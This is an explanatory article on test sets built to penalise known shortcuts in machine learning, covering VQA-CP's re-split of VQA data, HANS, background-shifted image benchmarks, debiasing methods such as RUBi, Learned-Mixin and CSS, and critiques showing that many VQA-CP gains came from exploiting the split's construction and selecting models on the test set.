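# Test Sets Built to Penalise Known Shortcuts: VQA-CP, HANS and Background-Shifted Image Benchmarks

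## What a shifted test set is and how it exposes a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task asks the model to use. Most photographs of cows show grass, so an image classifier that detects grass will get most cow photographs right but miss a cow on a beach. Researchers have therefore built shifted test sets, in which a suspected cue points to the wrong answer or to no particular answer, so that relying on it no longer works. Well-known examples are VQA-CP (questions about images, with different common answers in training and test), HANS (sentence pairs that test reliance on word overlap) and Waterbirds (birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds).

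The usual test leaves the cue unchanged. Engineers shuffle a collection of labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the model's average error over the training examples. The test is in-distribution because its examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. If grass accompanies cows in the training photographs, it accompanies them in the test photographs too. This link between cue and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in this data but can weaken, vanish or reverse in other data.

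Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy problem to show the difficulty. In their training images every star sat at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training images: judge the shape, judge the position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three pass an in-distribution test, so adding more images of the same sort can't show which rule the network learned. Nothing in the training data favours shape, the rule people expect. The rule learned also depends on the type of network. This one was fully connected, and a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole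 image, could not have used position.

### The shift as a formula

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. The designer of a shifted test set deliberately changes one statistic, P(label | cue), the probability of a label given the cue. If 95% of the training images with grass show cows, the designer might lower that share to 50% or 5% in the test set.

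Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give the clean version. They treat each example as the product of four steps:

P(label) × P(cue | label) × P(task content | label) × P(input | task content, cue)

The "task content" is what determines the label, such as the bird itself. Between training and test only the second factor changes, and P(label | cue) changes with it. A model that ignores the cue has the same expected error under every such shift, which is why the comparison is informative. The shift changes the mix of examples but normally not their correct labels, so a waterbird photographed on land is still labelled a waterbird.

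### Three models and three tests

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of training cases. Model A uses only the cue. Model B uses the real feature and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the cue agrees with the label. Model C predicts the opposite of what the cue suggests. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction q of test cases, A scores q, C scores 1 − q, and B scores 85% for any q.

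| Cue agrees with the label in | Model A (cue only) | Model B (real feature) | Model C (opposite of cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of test cases (in-distribution) | 95% | 85% | 5% |
| 50% of test cases | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 5% of test cases (reversed) | 5% | 85% | 95% |

The in-distribution test fails to reveal the shortcut and also ranks the shortcut model first. Standard training can produce A even when it works as intended. Suppose a model can use both the cue and B's feature, and their errors are independent. The two conflict in 18.5% of training cases, and the cue is right in about 77% of those conflicts (0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all cases, against 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%). The model therefore minimises its average error by always following the cue.

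C scores highest on the reversed test, with 95%, although it has learned no more of the task than A has. The ranking is the reverse of the in-distribution one. Real data can show a similar pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) traces a negative correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy to noisy labels combined with nuisance features. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) built something close to C for VQA-CP, a random guesser with inverted odds, and it beat the published methods on yes/no questions.

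So a shifted score needs an in-distribution score beside it, and both must come from the same trained model. Retraining on different data before taking the second score, a habit that Teney and colleagues criticise, amounts to scoring two models. With both scores in hand a little algebra gives the rest. Let a be the accuracy where cue and label agree and d the accuracy where they conflict. Any test score is then q·a + (1 − q)·d, and two scores at different values of q yield a and d. For A they are 100% and 0%, for C 0% and 100%, for B 85% and 85%. (This assumes that the test changes nothing except q, which real tests only approximate.)

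Many benchmarks report such a breakdown directly. A group is all examples with the same label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A and C both have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A test set where the cue matches the label in half the examples also keeps C from scoring well, but A, C and random guessing would all score about 50% on it.

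*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a real counterpart of A and B. In its Colored MNIST task, a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. A model that used only colour would therefore score about 85% in training and 10% at test. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, close to model A. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

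### Choosing the model is part of the test

Researchers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on some held-out data. This process, called model selection, is also how they choose the training settings and when to stop training. If they choose among A, B and C by in-distribution score, they keep A. If they use the reversed test instead, they keep C, so they don't select B either way.

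In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured how much the way settings are selected affects results. They tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for which Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, among other methods. IRM is a debiasing method, meaning a change to training, or to a trained model, that aims to reduce the use of a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, averaged over environments held out in turn, IRM scored 51.8% when they selected settings on data like the training data, 36.3% when they selected by leaving out one training environment at a time, and 70.2% when they selected on data like the test data. Standard training scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% under the same rules. IRM therefore had a large advantage, nearly 12 points, only when the person tuning it could see the shift in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the third rule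 as valid benchmarking, because an OOD test is meant to imitate a shift nobody has seen.

On average across the original paper's seven datasets, no method beat standard training by more than about a point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes this to show that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The original paper is more cautious, allowing that some of the competing methods might still beat standard training with equally good tuning and larger networks.

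### Ways of building the test

Designers can build a shifted test set by re-splitting existing data, writing new examples from templates, recombining parts of images, or finding natural examples. The method determines how much they control besides the cue and therefore, as *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out, which conclusions the result supports.

Re-splitting moves the examples of an existing dataset between training and test until the statistics of the two sets differ. VQA-CP's designers used this method to change the prior, which is how often each answer occurs for a given type of question, regardless of the image. Re-splitting changes the proportions but not the examples themselves, so anything else correlated with the cue shifts too.

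Templates give researchers control over every word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used this control to rule out rival explanations when they built HANS. Where an example depended on how a verb behaves, they kept only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the training data in each grammatical frame they needed. Templates also produce stilted English, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker."

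Recombining foregrounds and backgrounds lets researchers vary the background cue independently of the object. Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers from one photograph collection onto land and water scenes from another. This let them produce a series of test sets, each with a different share of birds on their usual background. The birds may look pasted, which would be a second, unintended change to the images.

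Selecting natural examples keeps a test set realistic but controls only which images it includes, so much depends on the selection rule. ImageNet-A consists of natural images that several strong classifiers consistently get wrong, which guarantees difficulty but doesn't identify its cause. ObjectNet, another image benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues list, adds controls that separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint.

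Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and should be difficult for most current models. The last requirement seems to me different in kind from the other two.

 It concerns where effort is worth spending, and it means that a test can expire as models improve without ever having been wrong.

### What a low or a high score proves

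People commonly take a low score on a shifted test set to show that the model uses the shortcut, and a high score to show that it does not. Both inferences assume construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its users say it measures. This assumption is worth checking, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such benchmark can do poorly on another.

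A model can score low on a shifted test set without having learned a shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, added a line to one colour channel of small photographs regardless of what they showed, then made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27%, even though the line had never helped predict the label. A model may also lack an ability that the new examples require. It is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether this is the cause or the training data lacked similar examples, so Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave models a little extra training on examples from the challenge set. On a set that added irrelevant overlapping words to sentence pairs, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one model's original and challenge scores, which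 suggests that the training data lacked such examples. The extra training barely helped on a set with spelling errors, which suggests a weakness in the model.

Scores far below chance are harder to explain by inability, since a model that is guessing should score near 50% on a balanced two-way task. But a fixed default answer will also score near zero if all the hard cases share one label. Better evidence comes from changing the cue's role in training and keeping the test the same. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models to grade maths solutions, with a user's opinion as the cue, and to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. One value of the cue accompanied 95% of the training examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, and the test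 reversed this. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for which chance is 0.5. The models averaged 0.062 on maths and 0.271 on occupations, compared with 0.688 and 0.938 after training on data without the correlation. The models could therefore do much of the task, and the correlation in training accounts for most of the failure.

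A high score can come from using the cue backwards, as model C's did. A model can also drop the tested cue and pick up another. For example, when the stars and moons are in random positions, a rule that counts white pixels still passes. The new test may also contain a shortcut of its own. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored above 80% on a test of numerical reasoning, partly because 95% of the examples with "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence had the same label.

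Even if a model ignores the cue, the debiasing method may not be the reason. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes five spurious correlations planted in training data for sound classifiers, only four of which led to shortcut learning. Without a score for the same model under standard training, a reader could wrongly credit a debiasing method with preventing the fifth shortcut.

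## VQA-CP: visual questions whose common answers change between training and test

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, built a large dataset for the task. Crowd workers wrote three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs, and ten other people answered each question. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave the same one:

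accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

The workers had instructions to ask only questions that need the image, but a network given only the question still scored 50.39%. The best network given both the question and the image scored 57.75%. On yes/no questions, adding the image raised the score by about two points.

A model can answer many questions without the image because most kinds of question have one especially common answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". The question writers added to this bias because they could see the photograph and tended to ask about things in it, such as a clock tower. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. A model that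 picks the most common answer based only on a question's opening words is therefore using a shortcut.

### VQA v2: a second image for each question

Goyal and colleagues first tried to fix this by adding data. For each question, they showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question about the chosen photograph. "Is the man standing?" might now be paired with one photograph of a man standing and another of a man sitting, so a model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, has almost twice as many image-question pairs as the original dataset.

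The pairing worked in part. Answers within a question type became more evenly spread, with their entropy rising by 56% on average, and the question-only network's accuracy fell from 48.21% to 43.01%. Workers couldn't find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the exception is rare (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow). For about 9% of questions, the new answerers settled on the same answer as before. Pairing also does less for questions with many possible answers. If each white plate is paired with one that is blue, red or green, white is still the best single guess about plates.

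The larger problem is that the training and test data were balanced in the same way. Any answer prior left in the training data was therefore also present in the test data, so a model that learned it still gained accuracy at test time.

### How the VQA-CP split works

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem of models answering "2" to "how many" questions whatever the objects, and "white" to questions about colour. It introduced VQA-CP, for "changing priors", which keeps every photograph, question and answer and changes only which examples go into training and which into the test. Version 1 re-splits the original VQA data and version 2 re-splits VQA v2.

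VQA-CP combines the original training and validation data, since the answers to the official test questions aren't public. The questions are then grouped by type (the first few words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into another group.

A greedy procedure then assigns whole groups to training or test. It visits each group in turn and puts it in the test set unless it is already in training. At each step, it lists the words that occur in the test groups' question types and answers but not yet in any training group. It then moves the unassigned group that covers most of those words to training. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, the remaining groups go into training.

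Here is the procedure on six invented groups. The sixth, "are they" with the answer "yes", comes up only in the last column.

| Group visited | Where it goes | Words still missing from training | Group moved to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what color is the": red | test | what, color, is, the, red | "what color is the": white |
| "what color is the": white | already in training | red | "what color": red |
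| "is this a": yes | test | this, a, yes | "is this a": no |
| "is this a": no | already in training | yes | "are they": yes |

The test set contains all the "what color is the" questions answered "red" and all the "is this a" questions answered "yes". The training set contains those answered "white" and "no". "Red" and "yes" occur in training only as answers to other question types, so a model has some chance to learn what they mean.

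The split affects yes/no questions differently from colour questions. There are many colours, so training and test each get several. A yes/no question type has few groups besides "yes" and "no", and if one of these goes to training and the other to test, the right answer at test time is always one that never occurred in training for that type. In version 1 this happened to "is there a" questions, where the usual answer is "no" in training and "yes" in test. Agrawal and colleagues found that every model they tried dropped by around 70% on these questions.

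The original procedure assigns groups greedily, as described above, though some later papers, including *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe the assignment as random. Agrawal and colleagues made further splits with different random seeds to check that their results didn't depend on one of them, so the procedure does involve some randomness, probably in the order in which it visits the groups.

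Version 2 has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 images and 220,000 test questions on 98,000 images. Leaving out words like "is" and "the", 99.01% of the distinct words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. "White" and "black" are common training answers to "what color" questions, while "red" is the most frequent one in the test. For "what sport" the favourite changes from tennis to baseball. (The switch from tennis to skiing, which later papers sometimes quote for version 2, belongs to version 1.)

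Nearly all the test photographs must also appear in training with other questions, because the training and test image counts add up to 219,000 but the merged data contains only about 123,000 photographs. A low score therefore can't be due to unfamiliar images.

The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) goes further and treats the drop in accuracy as a direct measure of shortcut learning, because only the question-answer pairing statistics change. That seems too strong. In the example, a model never trains on a "what color is the" question with the answer "red", so it has to apply what it learned about the colour from other kinds of question. It could fail to do that without relying on the prior.

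The split also targets only part of what a model can get from the question. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) found that the words after the question type contribute more to language bias than the type does. For example, "banana" suggests "yellow" more strongly than "what color" suggests any particular answer.

### The first scores

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested existing models separately on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2. The two training sets are nearly the same size (about 443,000 and 438,000 questions), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

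| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 19.36% | 11.70% |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% | 11.63% |
| Basic question-and-image network | 51.61% | 19.73% | 34.25% | 11.39% |
| Neural module network (NMN) | 51.62% | 27.47% | 38.94% | 11.92% |
| Stacked attention network (SAN) | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% | 11.14% |
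| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% | 11.96% |

The first row is above zero because annotators disagree, even though no pair of question type and answer occurs on both sides of the split. If seven people say "yes" and three say "no", the question belongs to a "yes" group, but the scoring rule also gives "no" full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier survey, criticised the rule for letting opposite answers both earn the maximum.

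A model that uses only the prior scores roughly 8.76%. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, scores far higher, so it clearly uses some information from the image. On number questions, though, every network scores within about half a point of the prior. On yes/no questions they all score below chance, which is hard to explain by inability alone.

The models also ranked differently on VQA-CP. SAN uses the question to decide how to weight the parts of the image, and NMN assembles a network from small modules according to the question's structure. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2 but lower on VQA-CP. The basic network, SAN and NMN scored within half a point of each other on VQA v2, but their scores spanned nearly eight points on VQA-CP.

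### GVQA: separating what is in the image from what could be an answer

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a remedy, the Grounded Visual Question Answering model (GVQA), which they built on SAN. They reasoned that a question indicates both what to look for and what sort of answer to give, and that ordinary models mix these up. A model learns from "What color is the plate?" that plates are white, when it should learn only that the answer is a colour.

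GVQA handles the two separately. One part receives the image and the question with its opening words removed ("plate"), and scores about 2,000 visual concepts such as "blue", "round" or "plate". Another part reads the whole question and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, for example colours. The model adds the two sets of scores and turns the sum into an answer:

P(answer) = softmax(F(concepts(image, shortened question) + cluster(question)))

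F is a few ordinary network layers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a grammatical rule extracts "shorts", and the model checks whether the concept scores support it.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN. Its lead averaged 7.14 points over four splits with different seeds. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. Accuracy on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number went from 21.74% to 22.14%. On VQA-CP v1, replacing the rule that extracts "shorts" with a learned network lowered yes/no accuracy by 28.76 points, but replacing the cluster predictor with a learned network changed the overall score by less than 0.2 points. The check for yes/no questions therefore seems to have mattered more than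 the use of clusters. On ordinary VQA v2, GVQA scored 3.78 points below SAN.

### Training against a question-only model

Most later methods keep the ordinary network and add a second model during training that receives only the question. Its predictions show how well the answer can be predicted from the question alone, and the training procedure discourages the main model from relying on that shortcut. At test time, the main model runs without the second one.

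Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set the two models against each other. A VQA network first converts the question into a list of numbers, its encoding. The question-only model tries to predict the answer from that encoding, and the main network adjusts the encoding to make this hard while still answering correctly itself:

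min over the main network, max over the question-only model: L(main) − λ₁ · L(question-only)

L is each model's loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and λ₁ sets how hard the main network works against its opponent. If λ₁ is too large, the encoding loses even the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore subtracted a further term:

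λ₂ · [H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)]

H is entropy, which here measures how uncertain a prediction is. The term rewards the network when its predictions are uncertain before it uses the image and certain afterwards. With both terms, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 33.29%. UpDn, a stronger network that works from detected objects, rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell by more than ten on questions in the "other" category.

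VQA-CP has no validation set, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a proper one, because its priors would have to differ from those of both the training and test sets. They tried values of λ₁ and λ₂ around a starting point and reported the best.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the question-only model to change how much each example counts. It produces a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and the mask multiplies the main network's scores:

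masked scores = main(image, question) × σ(mask(question))

Here σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the network learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the network learns more. A second loss trains the question-only part to predict the answer on its own, which keeps it good at capturing the prior.

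RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own base network from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP, but lowered it by about two points on VQA v2. A simpler method, drawing the training examples so that all answers to a question type were equally frequent, raised the same network's VQA-CP accuracy to 42.11%.

### Learned-Mixin and its entropy term

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, also reweight the examples in effect, but start from probability theory. They first train a model that sees only the question type and gives each answer a probability b. They then train the main model, with probabilities p, as one half of a pair:

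Bias product: softmax(log p + log b)

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling. It's the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent once the answer is known (and, strictly, after dividing by how common each answer is overall). Real data often breaks that assumption. In a test on artificially altered text, the main model learned when the other half was likely to be wrong and subtracted its contribution, which left it biased in the opposite direction. So Clark and colleagues let the main model decide, example by example, how far to trust b:

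Learned-Mixin: softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The weight g(x) is never negative, and the main model learns it along with everything else. Suppose 80% of the training answers to some question type are "white" and 20% "red", and the main model has no preference yet. The loss on an example then depends on g as follows:

| Weight g | Loss if the answer is "white" | Loss if the answer is "red" |
|---|---|---|
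| 0 (question-only model has no effect) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 (bias product) | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.83 |

A model can escape all this by learning the prior itself and setting g to zero, and Clark and colleagues saw that happen. Their last version, Learned-Mixin +H, adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

The entropy H is highest when g is zero, so the penalty pushes g up and keeps the question-only half at work.

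The entropy term can push g too high. Suppose that in the white-and-red example the photographs contained no information at all. The two models together would then fit the training data best by predicting 80% white. At g = 1 the main model can predict 50/50. At g = 2 the question-only model already gives 94% white, so the main model has to predict 20% white and 80% red, reversing the prior. At test time the main model is used alone, so it would favour the answers that were rare in training. Clark and colleagues list g for eight training questions, and with the entropy term it is above 1 for seven of them.

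On VQA-CP v2, the base model scored 39.18%, the bias product 39.93%, Learned-Mixin 48.69%, and Learned-Mixin with the entropy term 52.05%. The strength of the entropy term, w, was chosen on the test set because there was no suitable validation set, which the paper calls an important caveat. The paper also applies the methods to other tasks, including HANS.

### Counterfactual samples

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, changed the training examples. Their method, CSS, removes the part of the image or question that an answer depends on and teaches the model that the old answer no longer holds. Take a photograph of a man in a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?". CSS first estimates how much each detected object contributes to the correct answer:

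contribution of object i = sum of the entries of ∂P(correct answer)/∂(features of object i)

CSS masks the objects that contribute most to the answer, here the tie, and then labels the masked image without human help. To do this, it runs the model on only those objects and removes the model's top answers from the list of correct ones. If the model predicts "green" from the tie alone, the label for the picture without the tie becomes, in effect, "not green". CSS does the same with questions, masking "tie" and leaving "what color" in place.

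CSS did little by itself, lifting UpDn from 39.68% to 41.16% on VQA-CP v2. On top of Learned-Mixin +H it gave 58.95%, a record at the time. Chen and colleagues put the results for UpDn side by side, after rerunning RUBi and Learned-Mixin +H themselves:

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
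| Adversarial, both terms | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% | 62.75% |
| RUBi | 45.23% | 64.85% | 11.83% | 44.11% | 50.56% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 52.45% | 69.81% | 44.46% | 45.54% | 61.64% |
| Learned-Mixin +H with CSS | 58.95% | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% | 59.91% |

The scores in the last column come from separate models retrained on VQA v2. Chen and colleagues still take the small gap between 58.95% and 59.91% as a sign that CSS reduces language bias.

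These scores are now out of date, but researchers still use VQA-CP. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the benchmark's two versions the main benchmarks for bias in VQA models.

Between 2018 and 2020, the best VQA-CP result for the UpDn model rose by 19 points. Accuracy doubled on yes/no questions and quadrupled on number questions, but rose by only two points on "other" questions, which include most questions about colours, objects and sports. Better use of the image should have improved accuracy on these questions too. Teney and colleagues argued in 2020 that many of the methods had benefited from their designers' knowledge of how the split was made.

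## How methods scored well on VQA-CP without using the image better

Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP to test whether models rely on answer priors. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues traced much of the progress on the benchmark to three habits: researchers built methods around the known construction of the split, chose settings and stopping times by the test score, and measured in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

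### Why the common answers reverse

For a given type of yes/no question, VQA-CP often puts the questions answered "yes" on one side of the train/test split and those answered "no" on the other. Anyone who knows this can score well on these questions by giving whichever answer was rarer in training. This works much less well for colour questions, because ruling out "white" still leaves every other colour.

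An ordinary model estimates P(answer | question, image). Teney and colleagues argue that many VQA-CP methods in effect estimate

P(answer | question, image, question type, split)

where "split" means training or test. In VQA v2 the split is random and carries no information about the answer. In VQA-CP it depends on the question type and the answer, so it gives part of the answer away.

Methods differ in how explicitly they use this. The second model in Learned-Mixin takes as input the question type, which is the variable that defines the split. Adversarial training and RUBi only push the main model away from whatever answer the question suggests, but on a yes/no question that also pushes it towards the rarer answer. "Unshuffling" can divide the training data by any feature, but scores best on VQA-CP when it uses the question's opening words. Many of these methods would fail or need considerable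 rework if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the objects in the image.

### Baselines with no practical use

To find out how much this knowledge is worth, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless baselines. The crudest ignores the image. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for each of 65 question types, then draws answers at random in those proportions. An inverted version draws them in proportion to one divided by the count. With only two answers, this swaps their shares. If "no" makes up 95% of the training answers and "yes" 5%, then

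P(yes) = (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/95) = 95%

An answer with a count of zero stays at zero, so the rare answer must appear at least occasionally in training. It probably comes from annotators who disagreed with the majority, since a question in a "no" group can still have a few votes for "yes".

Another baseline takes a trained UpDn network, throws away its favourite answer at test time and gives the runner-up. The random-image regulariser is closer to the published methods. It pairs training questions with images that belong to other questions, and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high probability there:

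loss = L(correct image) + λ · P(correct answer | question, random image)

The probabilities add up to one, so pushing down the correct answer pushes up the others. The weight λ sets how hard.

The held-out column in the table gives the same model's in-distribution accuracy, measured on 8,000 examples from the training set that the model did not train on.

| Baseline | Held-out | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | VQA v2, retrained |
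|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 31.98% |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| UpDn, standard training | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
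| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

The inverted guesser beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions without using the images. Masking the top answer nearly doubled UpDn's yes/no accuracy but cut its held-out score by more than half.

The two yes/no scores for UpDn, 42.98% and 82.44%, add up to more than 100% because the scoring rule can credit both answers when annotators disagree. A coin toss would therefore score about 63%, half of that sum, rather than 50%. The random guesser got 65.55% on the yes/no questions of VQA v2, where the two answers are about equally common. Adversarial training raised UpDn's yes/no score on VQA-CP by about 23 points to 65.49%, which is roughly the level of coin tossing.

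The scores in the table also imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% number and 56% other. According to Teney and colleagues, a simple classifier can identify a question's type from its text with over 99% accuracy. One could therefore use the inverted guesser for yes/no and number questions, and a plain UpDn trained only on "other" questions for the rest, where it scores 45.96%. This combination would score about 57% overall, close to the record CSS had set, and would ignore the image for 44% of the questions.

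### What retraining and test-set selection concealed

With λ at 12, the random-image regulariser raised the test score by more than 16 points and lowered the in-distribution held-out score by more than 10. Most papers' evaluations would not have shown this drop, because they retrained the model on VQA v2 before measuring the in-distribution score. After retraining, the method scored only 2.7 points below standard training. The gap was smaller because yes and no answers are nearly balanced in VQA v2, so inverting the prior changes little.

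Even after retraining, UpDn with its top answer masked lost 28 points on VQA v2. But most published methods have an adjustable strength, and a method like that can appear to do almost no harm on that dataset.

The choice of λ is an example of selecting a model on the test set. A weight of 12 gives the best overall score on the VQA-CP test, and a weight of 5 gives the best test score on "other" questions. Some researchers admitted the problem but said they used the test set because there was no validation set. Choosing when to stop training by test score can also favour an undertrained network. Inverted random guesses beat a trained network on yes/no questions, so a network may score higher early in training than at the end. Teney and colleagues call this practice flawed but followed it in their own experiments, reporting the epoch (pass through the training data) with the highest test accuracy.

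Accuracy on "other" questions did show a sign of real improvement at λ = 5, rising from 43.95% to 45.99%. Random guessing can't explain this gain because these questions have over a thousand possible answers. Held-out accuracy on the same type of question fell from 55.66% to 53.40%. The evidence for a real improvement is thin, however, because training a plain UpDn on "other" questions alone gave 45.96%, almost the same gain without the regulariser. Adding the regulariser to that network raised the test score to 47.95% at best, and again lowered the held-out score by about two points. The results are also single figures without a measure of spread, and one NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* asked for statistical significance.

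### Training models to look at the right region, or the wrong one

Other methods tried directly to make models use the image. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) relies on maps of where people looked when they answered a question. It measures how sensitive the correct answer's probability is to each image region, and penalises the network when its ranking of the regions differs from the human one. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) separates important regions from unimportant ones instead of ranking them all. It also penalises the network if the most important region supports a wrong answer more than the right one. Both scored eight to ten points higher than UpDn on VQA-CP v2.

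Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the higher scores came from training the network to use the right regions. They reversed the human importance scores, so that the network learned to favour regions people had ignored. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn at every epoch. The base UpDn scored 40.1% on the test set. Each figure below is a mean over five runs.

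| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those people used | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people ignored | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn each epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method. This doesn't prove the versions equal, but the largest gap in the table is 0.2 points, while the gains to be explained are eight or nine points. The versions also tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. HINT with the correct regions agreed in this sense with its other versions on about 90% of the test set, and with the base network on 83.6%.

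What all the versions had in common was a worse fit to the training data. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and accuracy on VQA v2 fell as well. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work as regularisation: they stop the network from fitting the training priors so closely. To check, they added a term that tells the network, for some examples, that every answer is wrong:

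loss = BCE(predictions, correct answers) + BCE(predictions, all zeros)

The extra term uses binary cross-entropy (BCE), a penalty that treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. It gave 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, with no human attention maps. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that HINT and SCR scored well because of better grounding, meaning answers that rely on the relevant part of the image.

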